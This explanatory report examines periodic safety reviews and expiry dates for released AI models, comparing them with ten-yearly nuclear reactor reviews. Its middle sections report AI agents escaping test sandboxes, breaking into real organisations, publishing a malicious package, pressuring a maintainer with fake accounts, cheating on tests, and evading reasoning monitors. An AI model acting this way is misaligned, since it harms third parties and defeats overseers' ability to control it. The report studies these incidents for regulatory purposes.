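# Periodic safety review and expiry dates for released AI models

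## What it means for a safety approval to go out of date

A safety approval is a decision that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It is based on the evidence available at the time, which may become outdated while the product is still in use. Regulators have two standard ways of dealing with this. They can require a periodic review, a full reassessment at fixed intervals, or they can put an expiry date on the approval, so that it lapses unless the holder renews it. Nuclear reactors, medical devices and some hiring software are already subject to one of these rules.

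AI models raise the same problem on a shorter timescale. A released model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, through the company's service or by downloading it. Developers of the most capable models test them before release, but there is much less agreement about what should happen to the verdict from those tests six or twelve months later.

### What a developer decides at release

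The decision usually starts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers measure, for example, whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer then adds safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching for accounts that misuse the service. Many developers have written documents, known as safety frameworks, that set out in advance how test results affect the decision. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer applies stated safeguards if a model's measured capabilities cross a stated threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

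OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For the release, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model works with tools. The company also reported that Astra has more control than its predecessor over the reasoning text that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors in adversarial tests. The details are in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards.

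A safety case is a more demanding kind of justification. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that the company's tests indicate Gemini lacks at least one of these. Six outside reviewers worked on this case for three months and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not establish whether the company had used the case in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate, before release,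 a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "approval" of an AI model is therefore usually a company's own decision.

The form of release determines how much the company can do about that decision later. Users send requests to a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can add a filter, close an account, replace the model or switch it off. An open-weight model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, are available for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can keep using and sharing it. The developer cannot make those users install a corrected version, and some will know how to remove the safeguards by further training.

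### How a justification fails while the weights stay the same

A safety approval can go out of date because the assumptions that justify it can stop being true, even though the model's weights do not degrade with age. These assumptions concern the model and its surrounding software, the safeguards, the tests, and the outside world.

A company releases a hypothetical model, Larch, as a hosted service in January. Larch does badly on a test of hacking skill, refuses most harmful requests, and runs in a chat window with no other software attached. The company concludes that Larch adds little to what an amateur attacker could already do. By December the weights have not changed, but the company has connected Larch to a web browser and to a program that runs code. Users have found a prompt that gets past its refusals. Researchers have shown that Larch does far better on the hacking test when a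 second program breaks the task into steps for it. Criminal groups that used to ignore chatbots now use them daily. The company's conclusion was reasonable given the evidence in January, but each of these developments removes one of the premises it relied on.

Developers routinely add tools and uses to released models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which does not change after certification, with AI systems, which continue to change through further training, new data and wider access to tools. OpenAI's change log for the Astra system card (2026) shows that on 29 September, 26 days after release, the company added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A week earlier, it had noted changes to some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Keeping such a log is good practice,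 but a reader who relied on the 3 September card would not have known about dots. Whether a safety case covers an addition like this depends on how "the model" is defined. Reviewers of the Gemini safety case could not tell whether it applied only to the language model or also to the memory, tools and guardrails around it.

Safeguards can fail in ways that testers did not think to try. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could bypass a model's safety training. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable versions, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed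 the problem.

The tests behind a safety approval can also become outdated. Anthropic had less confidence in its risk assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the company's risk report, quoted in the Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026). Rerunning the same tests on the same weights will mostly reproduce the same scores, so a reassessment is useful only if the testers bring better methods or look at how people now use the model.

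Participants in a workshop on risk modelling listed the assumptions about the outside world behind their estimates: how often attackers try a given scenario, how much expertise each step requires, how well defences work, and how far a model's skill translates into practical help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on the workshop, recommends keeping a running record of these assumptions, with the evidence for each and the confidence in it, so that the people who maintain a risk estimate can see which parts new information has undermined.

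*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model may also become less risky over time as society's defences improve, and that a capability is dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. The paper suggests that a model whose first assessment was inconclusive might be labelled "no severe risk" after a monitoring period of, say, 12 months without clear evidence of such risk. An approval is out of date when the reasons for it no longer hold. The model may still be safe, but somebody has to find new reasons to conclude that it is.

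A safety case could state how long it remains valid. The Gemini reviewers recommend that anyone assessing a safety case get its period of validity and the justification for it, and they wanted the Gemini case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. That case depends on the model lacking capabilities, such as situational awareness, that the developer is actively working to add because they make the product more useful. Yet Gemini's model card assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also calls for safety cases that follow a system's capabilities through its whole life. How long a validity period can be justified is an empirical question that depends on how fast findings about released models go out of date.

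### Four instruments and their defaults

Besides periodic review and expiry dates, regulators use event triggers and post-market monitoring. An event trigger requires a reassessment after a specified change or incident, regardless of the date. Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence about a product after release and acting on it. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though a particular law may differ.

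| Instrument | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | The developer, at each due date | The developer supplies the evidence, but a regulator that wants the product withdrawn must justify that | The review is overdue and the product stays in use |
| Expiry date | The developer, before the date | The developer must show that the product is still safe enough | The approval ends and the product must stop |
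| Event trigger | Whoever learns of the event, usually the developer | Somebody must establish that the event happened and that it counts; the developer then reassesses | The product stays in use, and outsiders may never learn that a reassessment was due |
| Post-market monitoring | The developer, continuously | Whoever wants a restriction must find grounds for it in the evidence | The product stays in use and the evidence goes uncollected |

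The main difference, shown in the last column, is what happens if everyone forgets about Larch. Under yearly review, Larch is still online the following February, and the regulator has to notice the missing review, demand it, and perhaps go to court while people continue to use the model. If the approval instead expires after one year, the company loses its right to keep Larch online in January. It therefore has a strong reason to prepare its evidence on time, and the regulator does not have to prove that Larch is dangerous. But a harmless and useful product can disappear because of a late form or an understaffed office. Lawmakers can soften either default, by letting an old approval continue while the regulator considers a timely application, or by allowing the regulator to suspend a product whose review is late.

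Anderljung and colleagues distinguish supervision from licensing, and the burden of proof depends on which applies. A supervisory authority penalises non-compliance after the fact, whereas a developer that needs a licence must demonstrate compliance before deploying the model. If the licence has an expiry date, the developer must demonstrate compliance again at every renewal.

The specialists in the workshop on risk modelling did not agree on how often to update a risk estimate, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should trigger an update, rather than fixed calendar schedules alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists plausible triggers, including the release of a significantly more capable model, a newly documented attack campaign, a new test result, and the failure of a core assumption. Most of what happened to Larch would qualify. The shift in criminal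 habits might not, because it was too gradual for anyone to say on which day it had occurred. Slow changes like this are the best reason to set a review date as well. Triggers are also of little use unless somebody is monitoring for them. Some proposals, including one by Anderljung and colleagues, combine regular light reassessments with reassessment before large updates and incident reporting.

An open-weight release weakens all four instruments. If the company had published Larch's weights in January, an expired approval could oblige it to stop distributing them, but copies already downloaded would still work. A review could warn users and inform the next release, but it could not recall the model. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues, who want developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, give the example of holding back open release until it appears sufficiently safe.

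### Models, frameworks and licences

A law that requires "yearly review" has to specify what the developer or regulator must review. This could be a particular model, as with Larch, or the developer's safety framework, the general document that sets out its thresholds and promised safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had committed to updating the risk areas and capability thresholds in its framework at least once a year, but had not described how a risk discovered after release would lead to new risk modelling. It scored the company 10 per cent on that point. A framework can therefore be a few months old while the last full assessment of a model still in use is much older.

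Finally, a licence is a government's permission to carry on an activity. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity, such as deploying a given model, or the company. If a company-wide licence expires, all the company's models must stop at once, including those that nobody has doubts about. The regulator could also renew that licence without anyone looking again at a particular model.

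In December 2026, developers still make most release decisions themselves, and the EU's AI Act adds continuing duties for the most capable models. One rule with a time limit is about to take effect under New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed on 27 March, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statute asks for names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so the time limit applies to a company's registration rather than to a finding that its model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

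## How quickly safety findings about a released model go out of date

The best evidence about how long safety findings last comes from cases where someone re-examined a released model, or the records of its tests, and got a different result. Most of the well-documented cases date from 2026. Some results changed by more than half within a few months of release, and several became more reassuring.

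### Capability estimates

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work without human help, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of the time a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, moved to different testing software and calculated new horizons for 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both the old and the new figure for these seven:

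| Model | Released | Earlier estimate (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
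| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. The size of the change does not track a model's age. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 per cent after five months, from 138 to 214 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed after eleven. The original estimates were also very uncertain. METR had put GPT-5's horizon between 68 and 281 minutes, so the new figure was well within the original range. Only the later GPT-4's new estimate fell outside its old range, by less than half a minute. A developer whose safety case relied on the single figure of 138 minutes would have had to reopen it, but one that had planned for the top of the range would not.

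METR left out 19 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend, and some were no longer publicly available, so a reviewer who wants to repeat a test must first check that the model can still be run. The new figures also went out of date quickly. By March, METR had corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). The enlarged set of tasks was already "nearly saturated" by the time of METR's February progress report (2026), meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

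Testers can also get a different result by letting a model work for longer. They usually set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the test when the model has used them up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the testing company Irregular ran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, using models released up to and including November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so people outside government can afford it too. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million,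 which could take it past a threshold in a developer's safety framework.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a recent model that could complete hacking tasks of about 40 minutes 80 per cent of the time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks of about four hours at the same success rate, a roughly sixfold increase in task length. The 80 per cent standard is stricter than METR's.

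Larger budgets matter much less in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of problems outside hacking, comparing scores at budgets typical of published tests with scores at much higher ones. The average gain was about 12 percentage points on advanced mathematics and on a broad exam of expert knowledge, with wide variation between models. It was 1.3 points and 0.3 points on two sets of programming tasks. It was also 0.3 points on medical conversations, even with a several hundredfold increase in budget, so a release-day finding about medical advice would have barely changed.

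A capability estimate that was too low because the testers stopped too early was already wrong on the day of release, so it did not go out of date. But part of the problem grows with time. AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, more people can afford the larger budgets. An attack that was too expensive to attempt with Larch in January might be affordable by December.

Testers can also overrate a model. The Decoder reports that AISI found five models cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs on its hacking tests, without being prompted to. A tester who accepts such runs as genuine will credit the model with skill it did not show.

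A reviewer also has to know which weights the earlier testers used. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Strictly, this was a finding about a new model, but both versions had the same product name, so a customer could not have told from the name alone that the earlier results no longer applied.

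### Safeguards under attack

Measurements of safeguards mostly show how much effort an attacker needs, not how many months a safeguard lasts. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. But they could still get round the safeguards in some way on every system they tested. AISI had by then studied more than 30 advanced systems.

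A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) compiled success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model input designed to circumvent its safeguards. Developers had measured the rates shortly after release for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates fell slightly over that period, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. One crowdsourced study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

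Many safeguards already have weaknesses when a model is released, and what changes afterwards is how many people know about them. If a skilled tester can break a safeguard in an afternoon, how long it lasts in practice depends on who tries, how hard they try and whether they publish the result. For a hosted model, filters added later may also improve the protection. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that the cost of getting round safeguards is falling relative to the cost of building and maintaining them, which would leave the developer with more and more to repair.

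### The incidents of July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the outside world, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), agents found a way to cheat on the entire test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

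OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, describes them. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company and reached a database of several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

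The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January, but the first search missed the relevant records and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also revised its interpretation of the incidents. On 30 July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had repeatedly stated in their reasoning that the systems around them were simulated. In September, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements, and found that the models had dismissed evidence of being on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. When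 researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

The September analysis also weakened a hopeful observation from July. Anthropic had cautiously noted that the internal model was the most recent of the three and the only one to stop when it recognised that its target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same record, it kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

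These findings expose weaknesses in the assessments made before release. Anthropic stated that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. Once it had built such tests, it could run them on older models too. In one simulated set of coding tasks, Opus 4.6 tried to get out of its sandbox in 56 per cent of runs, seven months after its release. The figure was 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 59 per cent for Mythos 5, 15 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. But none of Anthropic's production models attacked in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack.

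Anthropic also used the three main incidents to check its safeguards, because the models had been running without the ones it ships to customers. The filters against hacking on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. An internal monitor that reviews records after the event would probably have missed the most serious one. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

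In nine of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test in July, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

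The incidents show that a release assessment can miss a serious tendency for months, even when the developer's own records contain evidence of it. They all happened in tests without the usual safeguards, and they do not show that Anthropic's released products were attacking anyone. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### Models that suspect a test

The newer models did better in the replications. In Anthropic's copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether newer models did better because they had been better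 trained or because they had noticed the test.

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer learns little from the results about how it behaves with customers. Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure does not mean that 96 per cent of the results were worthless.

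Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a second model scores whether awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice. The score indicated such a connection in 43 per cent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The criticism is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can say how much to discount a reassuring result.

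Bad results are easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer that dismissed such behaviour at release would have reason to reassess it.

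A released model with fixed weights does not become more likely over time to identify the same test as a test. The percentages above compare successive models, so they do not measure how quickly findings about any one model go out of date. After release, testers may learn more about how much the model's suspicion of being tested affected their results, and they may get better at imitating real use. These changes could overturn an earlier pass, and they do not happen on a fixed schedule.

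### Why an old model may become less dangerous

An unchanged model can become safer as newer ones overtake it, if safety is judged by how much the model adds to what people could do without it. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend continues, the leading model will be able to handle tasks about six times as long as the leading model a year earlier could. Someone with access to both has little reason to use the older one for an attack.

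Downloadable models strengthen the argument. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models. By the time a hosted model is a year old, an attacker may therefore be able to download a comparable one and use it without any company monitoring them, so withdrawing the hosted model would do little to limit what they can do. Defenders benefit from newer models too. AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding software flaws, and once an organisation has repaired a flaw, neither old nor new models can exploit it. METR's lower estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 also modestly support the argument, since they suggest that those models were never quite as able as people had thought.

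This argument assumes that attackers can use the stronger model, but they may not be able to. A developer may restrict a powerful new model to selected customers, or protect it with safeguards that take hours to break, while an older model with weaker protection stays available to everyone. The older model is then the easier target, and comparing it with the best existing model is irrelevant.

It also works much better for misuse than for a model's own conduct. If a company lets Opus 4.6 operate its servers, a better-behaved successor does not stop Opus 4.6 from leaving its sandbox unless the company switches to the successor. Older models did worse than most newer ones on that test, so for this kind of risk the case for replacing a model may grow stronger over time even though its behaviour has not changed.

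### From changed answers to a rate of change

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes the evidence behind a decision as a curve that declines until it crosses a threshold, at which point somebody has to certify the system again. The evidence decays at different speeds for different systems as users adapt, developers retrain models and new capabilities emerge. To draw such a curve for an actual model, testers would have to examine the same weights repeatedly on set dates, using methods that distinguish changes in the world from changes in the test. None of the cases above comes close to meeting these requirements. METR's table has two points for each model, taken from different sets of tasks.

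The dates are also misleading because they record when somebody checked. METR published new estimates when its tasks were ready, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may delay measurements or cause METR to skip a release. Anthropic reread its records because of an incident at another company. Seven months passed between the January run and its discovery, but the original assessment was unsound on that point from the start, so the gap measures only how long the problem went unnoticed.

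Estimates of the speed of AI progress measure how quickly new models overtake old ones, so they can't show how quickly safety findings about a released model go out of date. The estimates also go out of date quickly themselves. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models then beat both trends. When AISI let models use 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend for the past year's models was about 60 per cent steeper. In January 2026, METR had shortened its own estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because it lowered its estimates for old models and raised those for new ones.

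Reports of changed answers are probably also easier to find than reports of stable ones, because a tester who repeats an assessment and gets the same result has less to publish. The flat medical scores help offset this bias.

Still, these cases show that a developer cannot assume a finding about hacking ability, or about conduct in long unsupervised tasks, will hold for several years merely because the weights are fixed. Important revisions came within two to eleven months of a model's release, and Anthropic revised its reading of the July incidents in about six weeks. Setting a review interval from these numbers also requires a judgement about how large an error is tolerable and how much a new assessment would cost. The interval will also differ between the parts of a safety case. A $10 increase in the testing budget can invalidate a hacking score, one person can defeat a filter in an afternoon,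 and a single test that nobody had thought of before can overturn a claim about good behaviour.

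## Nuclear reactors: ten-yearly safety reviews and licences with an end date

Nuclear regulators have used both review dates and expiry dates for decades. In many countries the operator of a reactor reassesses the whole plant about every ten years, and the plant normally stays in service between reviews. The United States does not require a ten-yearly review, but its reactor licences end after 40 years unless the regulator renews them. Japan required reviews before the 2011 Fukushima accident, added a 40-year limit afterwards, and has since introduced repeated approvals.

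A reactor and its surroundings change far more slowly than an AI model's surroundings do, so the ten-year figure is of little use to AI regulators. The reasons for it are more useful, because most of them don't concern physical wear.

### What happens in a periodic safety review

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, publishes guidance that regulators in many countries use. Its guide to these reviews is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), numbered SSG-25. A proposed replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, is a July 2025 draft numbered DS535. The draft was still out for comment by member states in December 2025, according to *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards* (2025), a list of drafts from GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation. CSN (2026), from Spain's nuclear regulator, names several guides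 that were put to this year's meeting of the commission that approves IAEA standards, and DS535 is not among them. The 2013 guide therefore still appears to be valid, but the steps below follow the draft.

The operator carries out the review and remains responsible for it, even where it hires outside specialists. It first agrees with the regulator on the scope, timetable and standards. They also choose a cut-off date, after which they add no new standards or information. Several teams work at once, and they could otherwise judge different parts of the plant against different facts.

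The teams divide the plant's safety into 14 "safety factors":

- **The plant:** its design, the actual condition of its equipment, the evidence that the equipment would work in an accident, and ageing.
- **The safety analysis:** the study of specified accidents, the estimate of how likely accidents are, and the assessment of hazards such as fires and floods.
- **Performance:** the plant's own safety record, and lessons from other plants and from research.
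- **Management:** organisation and safety culture, operating limits and procedures, human factors, and emergency planning.
- **The environment:** the plant's radiological impact on its surroundings.

For each factor, a team compares the plant with current standards as well as with the terms of its existing licence. For the design, it goes through the standards clause by clause. The comparison with current standards is the most demanding feature of the method, since a plant can comply fully with the rules of 1980 and still do badly. But "current" leaves some room for negotiation, because a footnote defines it as the latest standards applicable to the plant, taking into account the national rules and what the operator and the regulator have agreed.

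The teams record strengths and deviations. If a deviation may breach the existing licence, the operator should act immediately, without waiting for the review to end. If the plant only falls short of a newer standard, the operator can make an improvement, argue that none is necessary, or show that none is reasonably practicable. In the last case it should document why and look at the problem again after a suitable time.

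The operator then combines the 14 sets of findings in a "global assessment" of the whole plant. This step is needed because problems can interact, and the plant as a whole may be unacceptable even if each of the 14 results is acceptable. It also allows a strength in one factor to compensate for a weakness in another. The operator has to assess the risk from every deviation it leaves unresolved and justify running the plant with those deviations.

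That gives the operator a lot of discretion, and South Korea objected that the draft described this step too loosely. It asked for the global assessment to be a documented, clearly structured safety case that addresses uncertainties, at least when the decision is whether to run a plant past its planned life. The drafters preferred to keep the guidance general to leave countries some flexibility, according to the IAEA's June 2025 table of comments. Anyone who designs a review for AI models will face the same problem, because a developer could claim that good monitoring makes up for weak refusals.

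Next, the regulator examines the operator's report. It may run its own calculations with different computer codes, ask for more improvements, and decide whether the basis of the licence is still valid. The two sides then agree on an improvement plan with a schedule and the money and staff to carry it out. The operator should complete most of the improvements long before the next review, and the public should receive a summary.

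The whole review should take no more than three years, and a second review usually takes less. Later reviews can concentrate on what has changed, but reviewers should still check explicitly whether the earlier review remains valid. First reviews of older plants sometimes reveal that the design documents do not match the plant.

In a December review of Larch, the hypothetical model released in January, the company would have to ask whether Larch, with its browser and code-running program, would be acceptable as a new release under the tests and safeguards that good developers use by then. Repeating the release tests would not be enough. Important findings about a model can change within months of its release, as the cases from 2026 show, so a review with a cut-off date three years before its conclusions would be badly out of date.

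### Why ten years?

DS535 gives ten reasons why ten years is an appropriate interval, each a kind of change likely to occur within that time. The table pairs each change with a possible counterpart for a released model.

| Reason in DS535 | Counterpart for a released model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| New standards, practices, technology, science or methods of analysis | Better tests, larger test budgets, new ways of drawing out a capability | Yes |
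| Modifications that together affect safety or make the safety documents hard to use | New tools, filters and instructions around the same weights | Yes, mainly for hosted models |
| Lessons from major events at other installations | Incidents at other developers | Yes |
| Hazards that change over time, with new information about them | More attackers, or more skilled ones | Yes |
| Significant ageing effects or trends | None, since weights do not wear out | No |
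| Accumulated operating experience | Usage records and reports of misuse | Yes, mainly for hosted models |
| Changes in how the plant is or will be operated | A chat model that customers now leave to work alone for hours | Yes |
| Changes in the natural, industrial or demographic surroundings | Other software and organisations that come to depend on the model | Loosely |
| Changes in staff numbers, competence or experience | Departure of the people who tested or monitor the model | Yes |
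| Changes in the operator's management | Reorganisation or new priorities at the developer | Yes |

Only the fifth reason is about physical ageing. A common argument against reviewing AI models, that their weights do not wear out, therefore applies only to that reason.

DS535 advises reviewers to look at the combined effect of all the operator's modifications, such as the total load on the electrical supply. Engineers may be right to approve each new pump as a small, harmless addition, but after 20 years the supply may no longer be able to power them all in an emergency. Similarly, the company behind Larch could reasonably approve a browser, a memory and a code-running program in three separate decisions without anyone having assessed a model that has all three.

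Lessons from events elsewhere matter for AI too. Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests only after OpenAI had disclosed an escape, and found intrusions up to several months old. A scheduled review would have been too slow, so the disclosure was the right trigger for that search, but a later review could still check whether every developer had done the same.

The two rows about staff and management receive much less attention in discussions of AI than in the nuclear guide. They may be especially important for older models, because a developer's best people are likely to be working on the next release, and an old model can stay in service after the people who understood its tests have moved to other work. DS535 also warns that waiting much longer than ten years between reviews could lose the direct knowledge people gained in the previous one.

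Two of the rows depend on the developer's access to the model in use. The developer of an open-weight model sees little of how people use it and has no record of the tools and further training they add. The developer could still review the published weights against new tests and new information about attackers, but the review would leave out much of what is essential under the nuclear guide.

DS535 bases the ten-year interval on a judgement that enough is likely to have changed by then, not on estimates of how often each change happens or how much risk builds up between reviews. A later section discusses what this reasoning implies for AI. Countries disputed some details of the draft. Saudi Arabia proposed an eleventh reason, which was that reactors on grids with a lot of renewable power now have to vary their output more often, putting extra stress on the equipment. The drafters replied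 that the review of plant design already covers this implicitly. China wanted the text to require operators to finish the review about ten years after start-up. The drafters declined because countries define the end of a review differently, and in some of them a review can count as finished before the regulator has accepted it. A law on AI would need to define when a review is finished, or a developer could meet its deadline by filing a report that the regulator has not read.

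The draft also advises against tying the interval to refuelling, even for future plants whose operators periodically replace the whole power module. AI models may likewise need periodic review even though developers replace them often, because a new model usually inherits the monitoring, the access rules and many of the assumptions of the old one, and these can go unexamined through several replacements.

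### France: 32 reactors at once

Operators typically planned to run reactors for 30 to 40 years, so the third or fourth ten-yearly review usually has to cover whether a reactor can run for longer, as the IAEA's *Use of Periodic Safety Review for Long Term Operation* explains. France reached this point with its 32 reactors of 900 MW. French reactor licences have no fixed end date, but the law requires a full review every ten years, and the regulator can impose conditions on further operation.

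EDF, the state-owned operator, submitted its proposals for the fourth review in 2013. The regulator, then called ASN, gave its position on them in 2016 and decided on the part of the review common to all 32 reactors in February 2021. It concluded that the reactors could run for another ten years if EDF made the improvements it had proposed and others that ASN added.

ASN took the safety objectives for new reactors as its reference, particularly those for the EPR that EDF was building at Flamanville. Engineers cannot turn a reactor from around 1980 into an EPR, but they can bring its safety closer to that standard. The programme includes equipment to spread and cool a molten core inside the building, a new way to remove heat from the containment after a severe accident, and an additional way to cool the spent fuel pools. It also includes a "hardened core" of emergency equipment that should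 keep working after an earthquake or flood more extreme than the original designers assumed. This last requirement came from the lessons of the Fukushima accident, so it is a good example of what a review against current knowledge can add.

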